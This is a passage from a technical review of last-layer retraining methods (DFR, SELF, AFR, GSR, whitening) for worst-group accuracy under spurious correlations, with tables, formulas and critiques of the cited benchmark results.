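where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and the noise terms are independent with variance 1. With $\mu = 0.1$, a classifier that uses one of these numbers is right 54% of the time. Adding up all 400 multiplies the signal by 400 and the noise by only 20, so the sum has a signal-to-noise ratio of 2 and is right 98% of the time. No part of the network represents the label, but the linear layer reads it almost perfectly.

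The layer has to learn its weights, though. If it estimates each weight by averaging $y z_j$ over $n$ balanced examples, its accuracy on new examples is about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{400}\,\mu^2}{\sqrt{\mu^2 + 1/n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares this embedding with one whose features carry twice the signal.

| Refit examples | $\mu = 0.1$ | $\mu = 0.2$ |
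|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73% | 98% |
| 50 | 88% | >99% |
| 500 | 97% | >99% |

The two embeddings look almost equally good with 500 examples but are 25 points apart with ten. A large reweighting set can therefore hide large differences in what the networks learned, and the refits on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI use 532, 728 and 3,678 examples at a time. Real features have correlated noise, so the exact figures for the two embeddings don't apply to them.

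### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe contributes. They studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe must memorize them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

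| Probe | Embedding | Part-of-speech accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | ELMo, first layer | 97.3% | 4.5 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained layers on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3% | 20.6 |

The linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags, so even a linear layer can memorize a lot. The probe with a hidden layer scored 92.8% on them, which makes its 97.3% on real tags very weak evidence about ELMo. The bottom row shows why baselines are needed, since layers with random weights came within 0.3 points of ELMo's second layer. Only selectivity separated the two, apparently because probes on the untrained layers relied more on recognizing individual words.

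Hewitt and Liang argue that a probe's results depend on its own ability to learn a task as well as on the representations it is given. Their findings are moderately reassuring about last-layer retraining, because linear probes were the most selective kind. Memorizing individual images also can't raise WGA, because the test images are new. Memorization helped probes trained on ELMo because the same words appeared again in the test data.

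On Waterbirds, the same species appear in the refit and test images. Whether a bird counts as a waterbird depends on its species, and the dataset draws on a collection of 200 species. A control would assign species to two classes at random, refit the last layer on balanced validation images and test on new ones. If the refit did nearly as well on random classes, the embedding would represent birds in enough general detail that a few hundred labels could sort them in any way. If it did much worse, the embedding would have grouped waterbirds together before the refit.

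*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) also designs its controls around structure that a probe could exploit. It uses probes to predict which internal states from a language model's written reasoning will help the model answer a question directly. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled version.

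Control tasks are flawed too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through a learned prompt, and it scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech tags. It was the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests had shown it to be the best. The paper traces the contradiction to the assumption that a representation can't hold information about random labels. If the tags depend on word identity and the embedding encodes word identity, some of the control accuracy comes from the embedding. A high score on random bird classes would be ambiguous in the same way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats low selectivity as a sign that one can't tell what the probe exploited, which is a weaker claim than that the feature is absent.

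### Controls for a claim about learned features

High worst-group accuracy after the refit does not by itself show that a network learned a core feature from biased data. Every comparison below should use the same reweighting examples and the same choice of penalty.

1. Refit the same network as it was before the biased training. Figures for this exist for Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, and they support the claim on the last two. For a network that starts from random weights, the baseline is a refit of those random weights, which the ColorMNIST experiment lacks.
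2. Refit a network that trained on the shortcut alone, as in the Dominoes control. For Waterbirds, this could be a network that learned to name the scenery from photographs without birds, which Kirichenko and colleagues already made for their reversed task.
3. Refit a network that trained from the same starting point on data without the shortcut. This measures how much of the core feature the shortcut cost, which a comparison with Group DRO can't do because Group DRO trains on the same biased data.
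4. Refit with control labels that follow the structure of the data, such as random classes of species.
5. Repeat the refit with fewer examples. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes the aim of a probe as measuring how easy a property is to decode, and a score from a single large sample says little about ease. Hewitt and Liang cite an experiment by Zhang and Bowman in which trained and untrained language networks looked almost equal until the probes had less data, at which point the trained ones pulled well ahead. Too little data can mislead as well. When Hewitt and Liang cut the training set for a harder grammatical task, accuracy on the real task fell sharply too.

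## Refitting without group labels, and what the balance of the data does

DFR can only balance labelled groups. Several later methods drop the group labels from the reweighting set, so they still work when nobody has marked the shortcut. They also help explain why the refit works. Early results suggested that refitting helps even on data as imbalanced as the training set, which shouldn't happen if balance is what matters.

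### Balancing classes instead of groups

The simplest of these methods comes from LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*. They train the network, then refit its last layer on half of the validation data, drawing each class equally often. This needs class labels but no group labels. They also ran their own version of DFR with the same fitting procedure, so the last three rows of this WGA table differ only in the balancing.

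| Last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, from class-balanced training | 72.6% | 66.3% | 67.4% | 60.2% |
| Refit on held-out data as they come | 88.0% | 41.9% | 64.6% | 57.6% |
| Refit with equal classes | 92.6% | 73.7% | 64.7% | 80.4% |
| Refit with equal groups (DFR) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 70.8% | 81.8% |

On average, the class-balanced refit reaches 94% of DFR's WGA, compared with 76% for the refit without balancing. The results differ a lot between benchmarks, and the group counts explain most of the differences. The next table gives the smallest group's share of the validation data before and after class balancing.

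| Benchmark | Smallest group, as collected | Smallest group, equal classes | Smallest group, equal groups | Class-balanced refit minus DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 11.1% | 25.0% | 25.0% | +0.2 points |
| CivilComments | 4.7% | 18.6% | 25.0% | −1.4 points |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 3.0% | 25.0% | −13.3 points |
| MultiNLI | 0.7% | 0.7% | 16.7% | −6.1 points |

Sagawa and colleagues had already balanced the backgrounds within each class of the Waterbirds validation set, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. The 92.6% is therefore not evidence that a refit works without group information. On CivilComments, balancing the classes nearly balances the groups. MultiNLI's classes are already balanced, so class balancing changes nothing.

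CelebA falls in between. Blond portraits are rare, and making them half of the data raises WGA by 32 points. But about 65% of the women in the class-balanced data are blond, compared with 11% of the men, so the new layer can still use gender as a shortcut.

LaBonte and colleagues also started from equal groups and gradually replaced the worst group with other examples of the same class. On CelebA, WGA was 88.7% with all 92 blond men, 78.2% with 23 of them and 61.1% with only two or three. The last figure is still 17 points above ordinary ERM, so class balance accounts for a good part of DFR's gain on CelebA. On MultiNLI, WGA moved only from 67.3% to 68.3% over the whole range.

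### Choosing points by disagreement

Class balancing can't find the blond men among the blond portraits. LaBonte and colleagues tried to find such examples automatically with selective last-layer finetuning (SELF):

1. Train the network by ERM, and set aside half of the validation set as a pool of unlabelled candidates.
2. Run every candidate through two models and measure how far their predicted class probabilities differ.
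3. Select the 20, 100 or 500 candidates with the largest differences and ask for their class labels.
4. Continue training the ERM network's last layer on these points, drawing the classes equally often. This starts from the old weights because so few points could easily mislead a new layer.
5. Use the other half of the validation set, with its group labels, to choose the number of points, the learning rate and the settings of the second model.

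In the variant that did best overall, the second model is a copy of the same network saved early in training. In another, it is the finished network with some of the last layer's inputs randomly switched off (dropout). Two other variants compare one model's predictions with the true labels and select its worst mistakes, which requires class labels for the whole pool.

The two-feature example shows why disagreement should pick out minority examples. Suppose both models share the same embedding and the same total weight $w_1+w_2$, but one gives the shortcut $\delta$ more weight. Their scores for an example then differ by $\delta(z_2-z_1)$. In a majority example, the core and shortcut readings have the same sign, so they largely cancel. In a minority example they have opposite signs, so the difference is larger. LaBonte and colleagues prove a version of this that holds whichever model relies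 more on the shortcut. The proof assumes that the two models have learned identical features, which is only approximately true of a network at two stages of training.

| Points for the refit | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 91.1% | 80.2% | 65.0% | 80.5% |
| Mistakes of the finished network | 92.6% | 83.0% | 72.2% | 62.7% |
| Mistakes of the early network | 92.2% | 80.4% | 73.3% | 65.8% |
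| Disagreement under dropout | 92.3% | 85.7% | 68.7% | 69.9% |
| Disagreement with the early network | 93.0% | 83.9% | 70.7% | 79.1% |
| DFR | 92.4% | 87.0% | 70.8% | 81.8% |

Refitting on examples chosen by disagreement with the early network comes within about three points of DFR on every benchmark. Choosing the early network's mistakes instead fails on CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy falls during training, so those mistakes are not a good guide to the minority groups.

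Better group balance explains only part of these results. On CelebA, blond men make up 2% of the examples selected by disagreement with the early network, compared with 1% of the pool, yet refitting on those examples gives a WGA ten percentage points higher than the class-balanced refit. Randomly selected examples do nearly as well, though with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. LaBonte and colleagues take this as a reason to question how much group balance matters. Tuning is another possible explanation for the gain, since they chose the settings of every SELF variant by WGA on group-labelled data and did not tune the class-balanced refit.

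After the refit on MultiNLI, the last layer still got almost all of the selected mistakes wrong, and LaBonte and colleagues conclude that it couldn't fit them without a change to the features. This would count against the idea that the embedding already holds what the network needs. However, a linear layer on BERT's 768-number embedding can normally fit any 500 points if it trains for long enough. The refit ran for only 500 small steps from the old weights, so the training may have been too short.

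### Weighting points by how badly the network predicts them

In *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) keep all the held-out examples but weight them unequally. Their method, automatic feature reweighting (AFR), trains the network by ERM on 80% of the training set, then refits the last layer on the other 20%, with weights that depend on how badly the trained network does on each example. If the network had already trained on these examples, it would predict nearly all of them correctly, and the weights would carry no information about groups.

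For example $i$, let $\hat p_i$ be the probability that the ERM network gives to the correct label, and let $\beta_{y_i}$ be one divided by the number of examples of that class in the reweighting set. The weight is

$$\mu_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_j}}$$

The factor $\beta$ balances the classes. The exponential raises the weight of examples the network gets wrong, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly. With $\gamma=0$ the method reduces to class-balanced retraining. The refit minimizes the weighted loss plus $\lambda$ times the squared distance between the layer's new and old weights. This penalty stops the layer from fitting a few hard examples and neglecting the rest.

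On Waterbirds, the reweighting set has about 736 landbirds and 223 waterbirds. Take a landbird on land whose correct label gets a probability of 0.95, and a waterbird on land whose correct label gets 0.2. With $\gamma=4.4$, their weights before normalization are

$$\frac{e^{-4.4\times 0.95}}{736}\approx 0.000021 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{e^{-4.4\times 0.2}}{223}\approx 0.00186$$

The waterbird counts about 90 times as much as the landbird, because a factor of 3.3 from its rarer class is multiplied by a factor of 27 from its poor prediction. At this value of $\gamma$, Qiu and colleagues found that waterbirds on land, about 1% of the images, carried 31% of the total weight. The other three groups carried 31%, 23% and 15%, so the weighted mix was much closer to equal groups than the original.

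| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| AFR | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% | 68.7% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

AFR is within three points of DFR except on CelebA. The CivilComments figures are much lower than those of LaBonte and colleagues because the two teams used different versions of the groups.

The weakness on CelebA comes from the weights. Blond women outnumber blond men 16 to one, and the ERM network often misclassifies both. Raising $\gamma$ therefore moves most of the weight to blond women, and accuracy on non-blond women drops before blond men get enough weight. Qiu and colleagues then trained a small neural network to find the most balanced weights it could from the class labels and the ERM predictions. It couldn't balance the groups either, so the limit comes from the information in those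 inputs rather than from the weighting formula. When they set the weights using the true group labels, on the same reweighting set, WGA rose to 86%. The embeddings therefore contained enough information about hair colour, but the network's mistakes didn't identify blond men well enough.

### Which methods still need group labels

Dropping group labels from the refit doesn't always remove them from the procedure, because somebody has to choose the settings.

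| Method | Group labels for fitting the layer | Group labels for choosing settings |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | yes | yes, for the penalty |
| Class-balanced retraining | no | no |
| SELF | no | yes, for the number of points, the learning rate and the second model |
| AFR | no | yes, for $\gamma$, $\lambda$ and the stopping point |

AFR's accuracy depends on the choice of $\gamma$. In runs with fixed settings, $\gamma=2$ gave 76.2% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, while $\gamma=8$ gave 84.1% and 61.0%. But choosing a few settings takes far fewer group labels than fitting a layer. On Waterbirds, Qiu and colleagues got nearly all of AFR's gain with five group-labelled images, while DFR fitted to that few did worse than ERM. LaBonte and colleagues report that SELF also performs well with 1% of the group labels, which is 6 images on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA.

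### The "free lunch"

Class-balanced retraining needs no group labels, so LaBonte and colleagues asked whether someone with only a training set should hold part of it back for this. Without any tuning, they compared class-balanced training on the whole set with class-balanced training on a random 95% followed by a class-balanced refit on the remaining 5%.

| Use of the training set | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
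|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on everything | 72.6% | 66.3% | 67.4% | 60.2% |
| Train on 95%, refit on 5% | 72.4% | 74.1% | 64.4% | 80.7% |

LaBonte and colleagues called the improvement a "free lunch" because it needs no additional data or annotations. They claim it for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, but the Waterbirds figures in this table show no improvement, so the evidence comes from the other two. The 20-point gain on CivilComments is too large to be chance. The improvement was puzzling because a random split leaves both parts equally unbalanced, and they left the explanation to future work. Refitting on examples that the network had already trained on gave almost no gain, as the memorization account predicts.

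They suggest that WGA fell on MultiNLI because the first stage needs all the data it can get. MultiNLI was the only benchmark where more data from the same distribution clearly helped ERM relative to DFR's gain: adding half of the validation set raised WGA from 67.4% to 69.2%. This explanation is weak because the rise is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, and holding out 5% removes much less data than they had added. The refit also lowered WGA, from 67.4% to 64.7%, when it used separate validation data and the first stage kept the whole training set.

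### Neural collapse and the widest margin

Hill and colleagues, a team that includes LaBonte and Muthukumar, tried to solve the puzzle. Their initial hypothesis combined two known effects.

The first effect is neural collapse. When a network trains for long enough, the embeddings of all training examples in a class can converge towards a single point, the class mean. Majority groups dominate that mean, so the last layer learns to separate points that mostly represent majority examples. Embeddings of new examples don't collapse, so the last layer can misclassify minority examples in the test set.

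The other effect concerns the refit. When a linear layer can separate the classes, gradient descent on the unpenalized logistic loss slowly approaches the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. Only those examples determine the boundary, so adding thousands of easy majority examples wouldn't move it. Earlier theory had shown that this classifier also gives the best WGA under certain conditions. A refit on held-out embeddings, which haven't collapsed, could therefore be robust even if the groups were very unequal in size.

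To test for collapse, Hill and colleagues measured

$$\mathcal{NC}_1=\frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_{\text{within}}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}^{\dagger}\right)$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$ measures the spread of features around their class means, $\Sigma_{\text{between}}$ measures the spread of the class means, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. Complete collapse makes this zero. An exact calculation on Waterbirds would have taken 150 GiB of memory, so they used random vectors. If $z$ has independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of $z^\top M z$ equals the trace of $M$, and estimating it this way takes about 2.3 MiB.

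The measure dropped in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly level, even when training ran more than three times as long as usual. It was similar on training and held-out data. This suggests that the networks hadn't collapsed by the time of the refit. However, the features measured on Waterbirds have 100,352 numbers each (2048 × 49), the size of a ResNet-50's output before it averages over 49 image positions. The last layer receives only the 2048 averages, which could be closer to collapse than the larger set of features, so this evidence is weaker than it looks.

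The evidence against the maximum-margin step doesn't depend on those features. Even after ten times the usual number of steps, the refitted layer was far from the maximum-margin solution. The theoretical bound on the remaining error after $t$ steps is proportional to $\log\log t/\log t$, which falls only from about 0.28 at a thousand steps to 0.19 at a million. The smallest margin in a group also predicted that group's test accuracy poorly, with correlations of about 0.3 on Waterbirds, 0.5 on CelebA and close to zero on CivilComments. Hill and colleagues rejected the hypothesis, and their tests with a small Swin Transformer, a different type of image network, gave the same result on Waterbirds and CelebA.

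### The group-ratio experiment

Hill and colleagues' other explanation is that the refit data were better balanced than they seemed. To test it, they controlled the group ratio, the size of the minority group divided by the size of the majority group in the same class. They removed examples to set the ratio at 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0, separately for the training set and the held-out set. They kept the classes equal in size and the total amount of data in each stage constant. When the held-out ratio is 1.0, the refit is DFR. For a fair comparison, they trained the ERM networks on the held-out data too.

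The refit clearly beat ERM only when the held-out set had a higher ratio than the training set. When the held-out set had a lower ratio, the refit did worse than ERM. A refit at a given ratio reached about the same WGA as ERM training at that ratio, most closely on CivilComments. The average correlation between the two WGAs was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, about 0.8 on MultiNLI, and about 0.75 on CelebA.

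A correlation measures only whether two accuracies rise and fall together, so it can't show how close they are. The correlation was also unstable on CelebA, dropping to 0.35 at one ratio, perhaps because the test set has so few blond men. The direct comparison is stronger evidence, and its result also held with the benchmarks' usual group sizes. A refit without class balancing, on held-out data with the same group ratio, was worse than ERM or within one standard deviation of it on all four benchmarks.

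Hill and colleagues attribute the earlier gains to implicit group balancing. The class-balanced refit on Waterbirds used validation data with equal groups inside each class. AFR gives more weight to examples that the network gets wrong, which are disproportionately from the minority groups. On CelebA and CivilComments, the comparison also favoured the refit because the baseline was weak. LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes in the first stage by repeatedly sampling examples from the rarer classes, which can make a large network's worst-group accuracy collapse during training. This doesn't happen when a linear layer is trained on a fixed embedding.

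LaBonte and colleagues quote earlier results that support the point about the baseline. Training the whole network with reweighted classes and early stopping gave a WGA of 78.9% on CivilComments and 76.8% on CelebA, compared with 80.4% and 73.7% for the class-balanced refit, although the early stopping used group labels. The refit still has a practical advantage, because it recovered roughly the WGA of the best class-balanced training even when the first stage used a poor balancing method.

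Hill and colleagues add that DFR probably sets an upper limit for any refit without group labels. Some combinations of methods on CelebA and CivilComments still beat every ERM network by at least one standard deviation. Hill and colleagues suggest that which examples are in the held-out set may matter, but with so many combinations, a few such cases are also likely by chance.

### Why equal groups are not always best

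On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy (WGA) fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues explain this with a result from *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), whose method learns the sample weights instead of fixing them in advance.

Group-robust sample reweighting (GSR) trains the network on 90% of the training set and gives each example in the other 10% its own weight, all equal at first. It then repeatedly fits the last layer to the weighted examples, measures each group's loss on half of the group-labelled validation set (the target set), and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss of the groups that do worst. It uses the other half of the validation set to choose which version to keep. Like DFR, GSR uses group labels, but it fits the last layer only to examples without them.

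The adjustment needs to know how the target loss $L$ would change if example $i$ had slightly more weight $v_i$ and the layer were fitted again. Because the last layer with a penalty on squared weights has a single best solution, there is a formula:

$$\frac{dL}{dv_i} = -\,\nabla L^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

The gradient $\nabla \ell_i$ determines the direction in which example $i$ moves the layer's parameters. The inverse of $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted loss, converts this gradient into the change in the fitted parameters. Multiplying by $\nabla L$ gives the effect of that change on the target loss. If the result is negative, the example should get more weight.

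In the best models, minority groups gained weight and majority groups generally lost it, but their weights didn't end up equal. According to Hill and colleagues, the best balance for MultiNLI keeps more of the majority groups than an equal split would.

An equal split can be worse for at least two reasons. The comparison with Group DRO already suggested one, which is that equal weights leave the hardest group with the lowest accuracy. For example, suppose one class lies at $+1$ on a line with noise of standard deviation 1, and the other lies at $-1$ with noise of standard deviation 0.5. If the classes are the same size, the threshold with the fewest total errors is about $-0.17$, which gives 88% accuracy on the first class and 95% on the second. A threshold of $-0.33$ gives 91% on both, but it minimizes the weighted errors only if errors in the noisier class count twice as much as errors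 in the other.

The other reason is specific to the data. Balancing the groups gives pairs with a negation word half of the total weight, although they are rare in training. The shortcut is weak, so removing it can help only a little, and the layer comes to depend on a few hundred unusual sentences. The best weights also depend on the amount of data.

GSR reached 78.5% WGA on MultiNLI, 3.8 points above DFR and slightly above Group DRO. It tied with DFR on Waterbirds and was 1.3 points behind on CelebA. Qiao and colleagues copied the DFR score from the 2022 paper and had changed some first-stage settings for MultiNLI, so GSR's lead there could come from better features. But they also ran a simpler version of GSR without $H^{-1}$, which reached only 74.7% on MultiNLI. The 3.8-point gap between the two versions came from the weights alone, and it amounts to about 34 sentence pairs if the worst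 group is the one with 886 test examples.

### What this does to the "already learned" claim

The results on data balance support part of the claim by Kirichenko and colleagues. On CelebA, the same features gave a WGA of 41.9%, 73.7% or 87.0%, depending only on the mix of examples used for the refit. A shortcut-reliant network's low scores can therefore come from the effect of its training mix on the last layer. GSR strengthens the case on MultiNLI, where DFR closed only 75% of the gap between ERM and Group DRO. GSR refits with learned weights and closes the whole gap, so much of DFR's shortfall probably came from its equal weights rather than from missing features.

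The group-ratio experiment also shows that fitting a new layer on unseen examples doesn't by itself make the network prefer the core feature. If those examples are as unbalanced as the training data, the new layer relies on the shortcut again, as least squares does in the two-feature example when it is fitted to the training mix. The information that makes the layer ignore the shortcut comes from whoever balances or weights the data, even when they do it indirectly through class labels or the network's mistakes.

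None of these methods tests how the core feature got into the embedding. Qiao and colleagues state that they assume ordinary training learns good enough features, and Hill and colleagues list the lack of a theory for this assumption as an open question. It may not hold everywhere. Qiu and colleagues also tested pneumonia detection in chest X-rays from two sources, where the source is the shortcut. DFR raised WGA from 4.4% to 59.8%, and AFR reached 56.0%. With two classes, both results are only slightly better than guessing, even though DFR used equal groups.

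## Errors made by the refitted layer

A refitted layer can classify poorly even when the embedding contains the core feature and every group is equally common, because the layer learns its weights from a small sample. The resulting errors lower decoded accuracy and can make good features look poor.

### More weights than examples

The Waterbirds refit has only 532 balanced images for 2048 weights, so the shortcut's weight won't be exactly zero, unlike in the worked example, which has unlimited balanced data. Each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water backgrounds, but the embedding also records many other details of the scenery. The waterbirds in the sample may happen to have slightly darker backgrounds, for instance, or the landbirds more tree trunks. A layer with more weights than examples will fit such coincidences.

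Sampling error can make the refitted layer's weight on the shortcut too high or too low, and either lowers WGA. In the worked example, a layer that gives the core reading a weight of 0.5 and the shortcut a weight of 0 is 84% accurate in every group. If sampling error gives the shortcut a weight of 0.1, accuracy falls to 79% in the minority groups and rises to 88% in the majority groups. A weight of −0.1 swaps these two figures. Averaging ten fits removes only part of this error, because all ten Waterbirds subsets contain the same 266 waterbirds.

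Instead of subsampling, one can keep all the data and give the rare groups more weight in the loss. With unlimited data, weighting each group by the inverse of its size works because the weighted loss equals the loss on balanced data. This stops working once the layer can fit every example, because the loss on each example is then close to zero and multiplying it by 20 hardly changes what the layer learns. The layer can still use the shortcut for the majority examples and fit the minority ones using coincidental patterns.

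### How much weight a rare class needs

Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) study the range between these extremes in *Thumb on the Scale*, where the refit has more examples than weights but not many more. They analyse rare classes rather than shortcuts. In their model, the rare class has probability $\pi_+$ and the common class has probability $\pi_-$. The embedding has $d$ coordinates with independent noise of variance 1, and its mean is $\mu$ for the rare class and $-\mu$ for the common one. The length $s=\|\mu\|$ measures how well the embedding separates the classes. The new layer minimizes the squared error on $n$ examples, with each rare example counted $\rho$ times.

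The weight that makes the two classes equally accurate depends on the ratio $\delta=d/n$:

$$\tilde\rho=\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}+\left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta}=\frac{n_--d/2}{n_+-d/2}$$

The form on the right follows by rearrangement, where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the expected numbers of rare and common examples. With unlimited data, the weight is the usual ratio of class sizes. With limited data, it is the ratio after subtracting $d/2$ from each class size, which reduces the rare class by a much larger fraction. A heavily weighted example strongly influences the fit, so the layer's error is smaller on it than on a new example of the same class. The loss therefore underestimates the layer's error on the rare class, and the extra weight compensates. If there are fewer than $d/2$ rare examples, no weight is large enough to make the layer equally accurate on both classes.

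At this weight, the accuracy in both classes is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s^2\sqrt{1-\Delta}}{\sqrt{\Delta+s^2}}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\delta}{4\pi_+}+\frac{\delta}{4\pi_-}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. As the sample grows, $\Delta$ shrinks to zero and the accuracy approaches $\Phi(s)$, a limit that only better features could raise. The difference between the two is the error made by the refit.

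The table shows this for $s=1$, which has the same 84% limit as the noisier core reading in the worked example. One in five examples belongs to the rare class, and there are five examples per embedding dimension.

| Fit | Rare class | Common class |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 51.9% | 93.5% |
| Ratio of class sizes, $\rho=4$ | 73.0% | 81.5% |
| Corrected weight, $\rho=7$ | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| Common class subsampled to equal size | 71.8% | 71.8% |
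| Unlimited data, $\rho=4$ | 84.1% | 84.1% |

The corrected weight scores 3.5 points higher than the usual one but still loses 7.6 points because the sample is small. Subsampling, which DFR uses, loses 12.3 points because it discards most of the common class. DFR recovers some of this loss by averaging over different subsets.

The correction matters less when the classes are further apart. With $s=2$, the value in the paper's illustration, the same equations give a worst-class accuracy of 94.3% for a weight of 4 and 94.5% for a weight of 7. The proof that the corrected weight is best also assumes that increasing the weight always helps the rare class and hurts the common one. Stromberg and colleagues show that for well-separated classes the best weight is smaller than the formula gives, though errors are rare in that case.

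They tested the formula on a ResNet-34 with two image tasks. One was to recognize straight hair in CelebA, where 21% of the portraits show it. The other was to tell aeroplanes from trucks in a set of small photographs, with aeroplanes cut to 9%. They trained the whole network, then refitted the last layer on random samples of different sizes, ten times for each size.

In the formula, $d$ is the number of directions that account for 99% of the embedding's variance, not the embedding's length. It is three for CelebA and two for the aeroplanes. With 20 refit examples, the formula gives a weight of about 5.3 for straight hair and 21.5 for aeroplanes, while the ratios of class sizes are 3.8 and 10.1. In both tasks, the formula's weight gave a much lower worst-class error than the ratio of class sizes. On CelebA, the best weight differed from the formula's even with 1,000 examples. In a third task,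 with deer and horses, the formula gave no valid weight at 20 examples, and no weight up to 60 made the two classes equally accurate.

These results support the direction of the correction, but the 20-example samples of aeroplanes and trucks contained only one or two aeroplanes each. The theory also doesn't cover a Waterbirds refit, where $\delta$ is about 3.8 if every embedding dimension is counted. Counting only the high-variance directions would bring the refit within the theory's range, but a new layer can also use the other directions, some of which carry useful information.

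### Why a penalized layer favours high-variance features

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, study a different source of error, the scale of the features. A feature that varies five times as widely as another needs only a fifth of the weight to move the score by the same amount, so it incurs a twenty-fifth of the usual penalty on squared weights. If the shortcut varies more than the core feature, the penalty favours the shortcut.

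To write this for a whole embedding, rotate it into uncorrelated directions and let $\lambda_k$ be the variance along direction $k$. If $v_k$ is the weight that the direction would have after rescaling to variance 1, then the fit minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_i \log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i\,v\cdot z_i}\right)+\tau\sum_k\frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

where $z_i$ is the rescaled embedding and $\tau$ the strength of the penalty. Whitening means fitting the layer to the rescaled embedding with an ordinary penalty, so the $\lambda_k$ disappear. The same preference exists without any penalty when gradient descent fits separable data, because the maximum-margin classifier it approaches is the separating layer with the smallest squared weights.

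DFR standardizes each number in the embedding, which puts them on the same scale but leaves them correlated. Suppose that 100 standardized numbers all encode the same information about the background and only one encodes the bird. The layer can put a total weight of 1 on the background by giving each of the 100 numbers a weight of 0.01. An L2 penalty, which sums the squared weights, is then 0.01, compared with 1 for the same total weight on the bird. An L1 penalty, which the original DFR uses, is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't favor repeated features in this way.

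When there are about as many examples as embedding dimensions, some directions have almost no variance in the sample, and whitening inflates noise by dividing by that variance. Holstege and colleagues used an estimate of the variances that corrects for this. In their simulations, the shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time and varied about five times as widely as the core feature. Whitening brought WGA close to 100% when there were fewer noise features than examples, and it still did much better than the ordinary fit when there were more. They also derived the weights of the whitened maximum-margin classifier for large samples with more noise features than examples. With the simulation's settings, these weights make the shortcut contribute about 2% as much to the score as the core feature.

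The benchmark experiments used a ResNet-50 or BERT trained by ERM, with a class-balanced linear layer then fitted to the embeddings of the same biased training data. On Waterbirds, whitening raised WGA by 13.5 points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardization. It also helped significantly on CelebA but not on MultiNLI. Newer networks gave similar results, except that standardization did as well as whitening on CelebA.

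The Waterbirds gain is good evidence that the layer was badly fitted, because every version used the same features and training examples. The variance argument doesn't explain the whole pattern, though. Standardization also moved the classifier towards lower-variance directions, yet the standardized version scored about ten points below the one with no preprocessing on Waterbirds. In addition, whitening helps only if the shortcut is the high-variance feature. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words in MultiNLI may not be the high-variance feature, and that a classifier may need them to judge entailment.

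Whitening added less to methods that already correct for the shortcut. It improved DFR and AFR on Waterbirds but made no significant difference to either on CelebA or MultiNLI. The Waterbirds gain may depend on an unusual split of the data. The paper's validation set has the usual 1,199 images but keeps the training correlation, so it includes only 13 waterbirds on land, compared with 133 in the standard set. Each balanced subset therefore has 52 images to fit 2048 weights. The paper's version of DFR also uses an L2 penalty instead of the original L1 penalty. Whitening might help the original method less on the standard data.

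### Skin lesions with coloured patches

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a refitted layer still uses the shortcut. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, looked for remaining reliance on it in the network's activations. They applied DFR to a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and on ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs to be classified as malignant or benign. Nearly half of the benign photographs and none of the malignant ones show a coloured patch stuck to the skin. To create the missing group of malignant images with patches, they pasted patches into 60 validation images and 479 test images. The refit used 240 validation images, 60 per group.

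| Group | ERM | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Landbird on land | 99.6% | 95.6% |
| Landbird on water | 86.5% | 91.3% |
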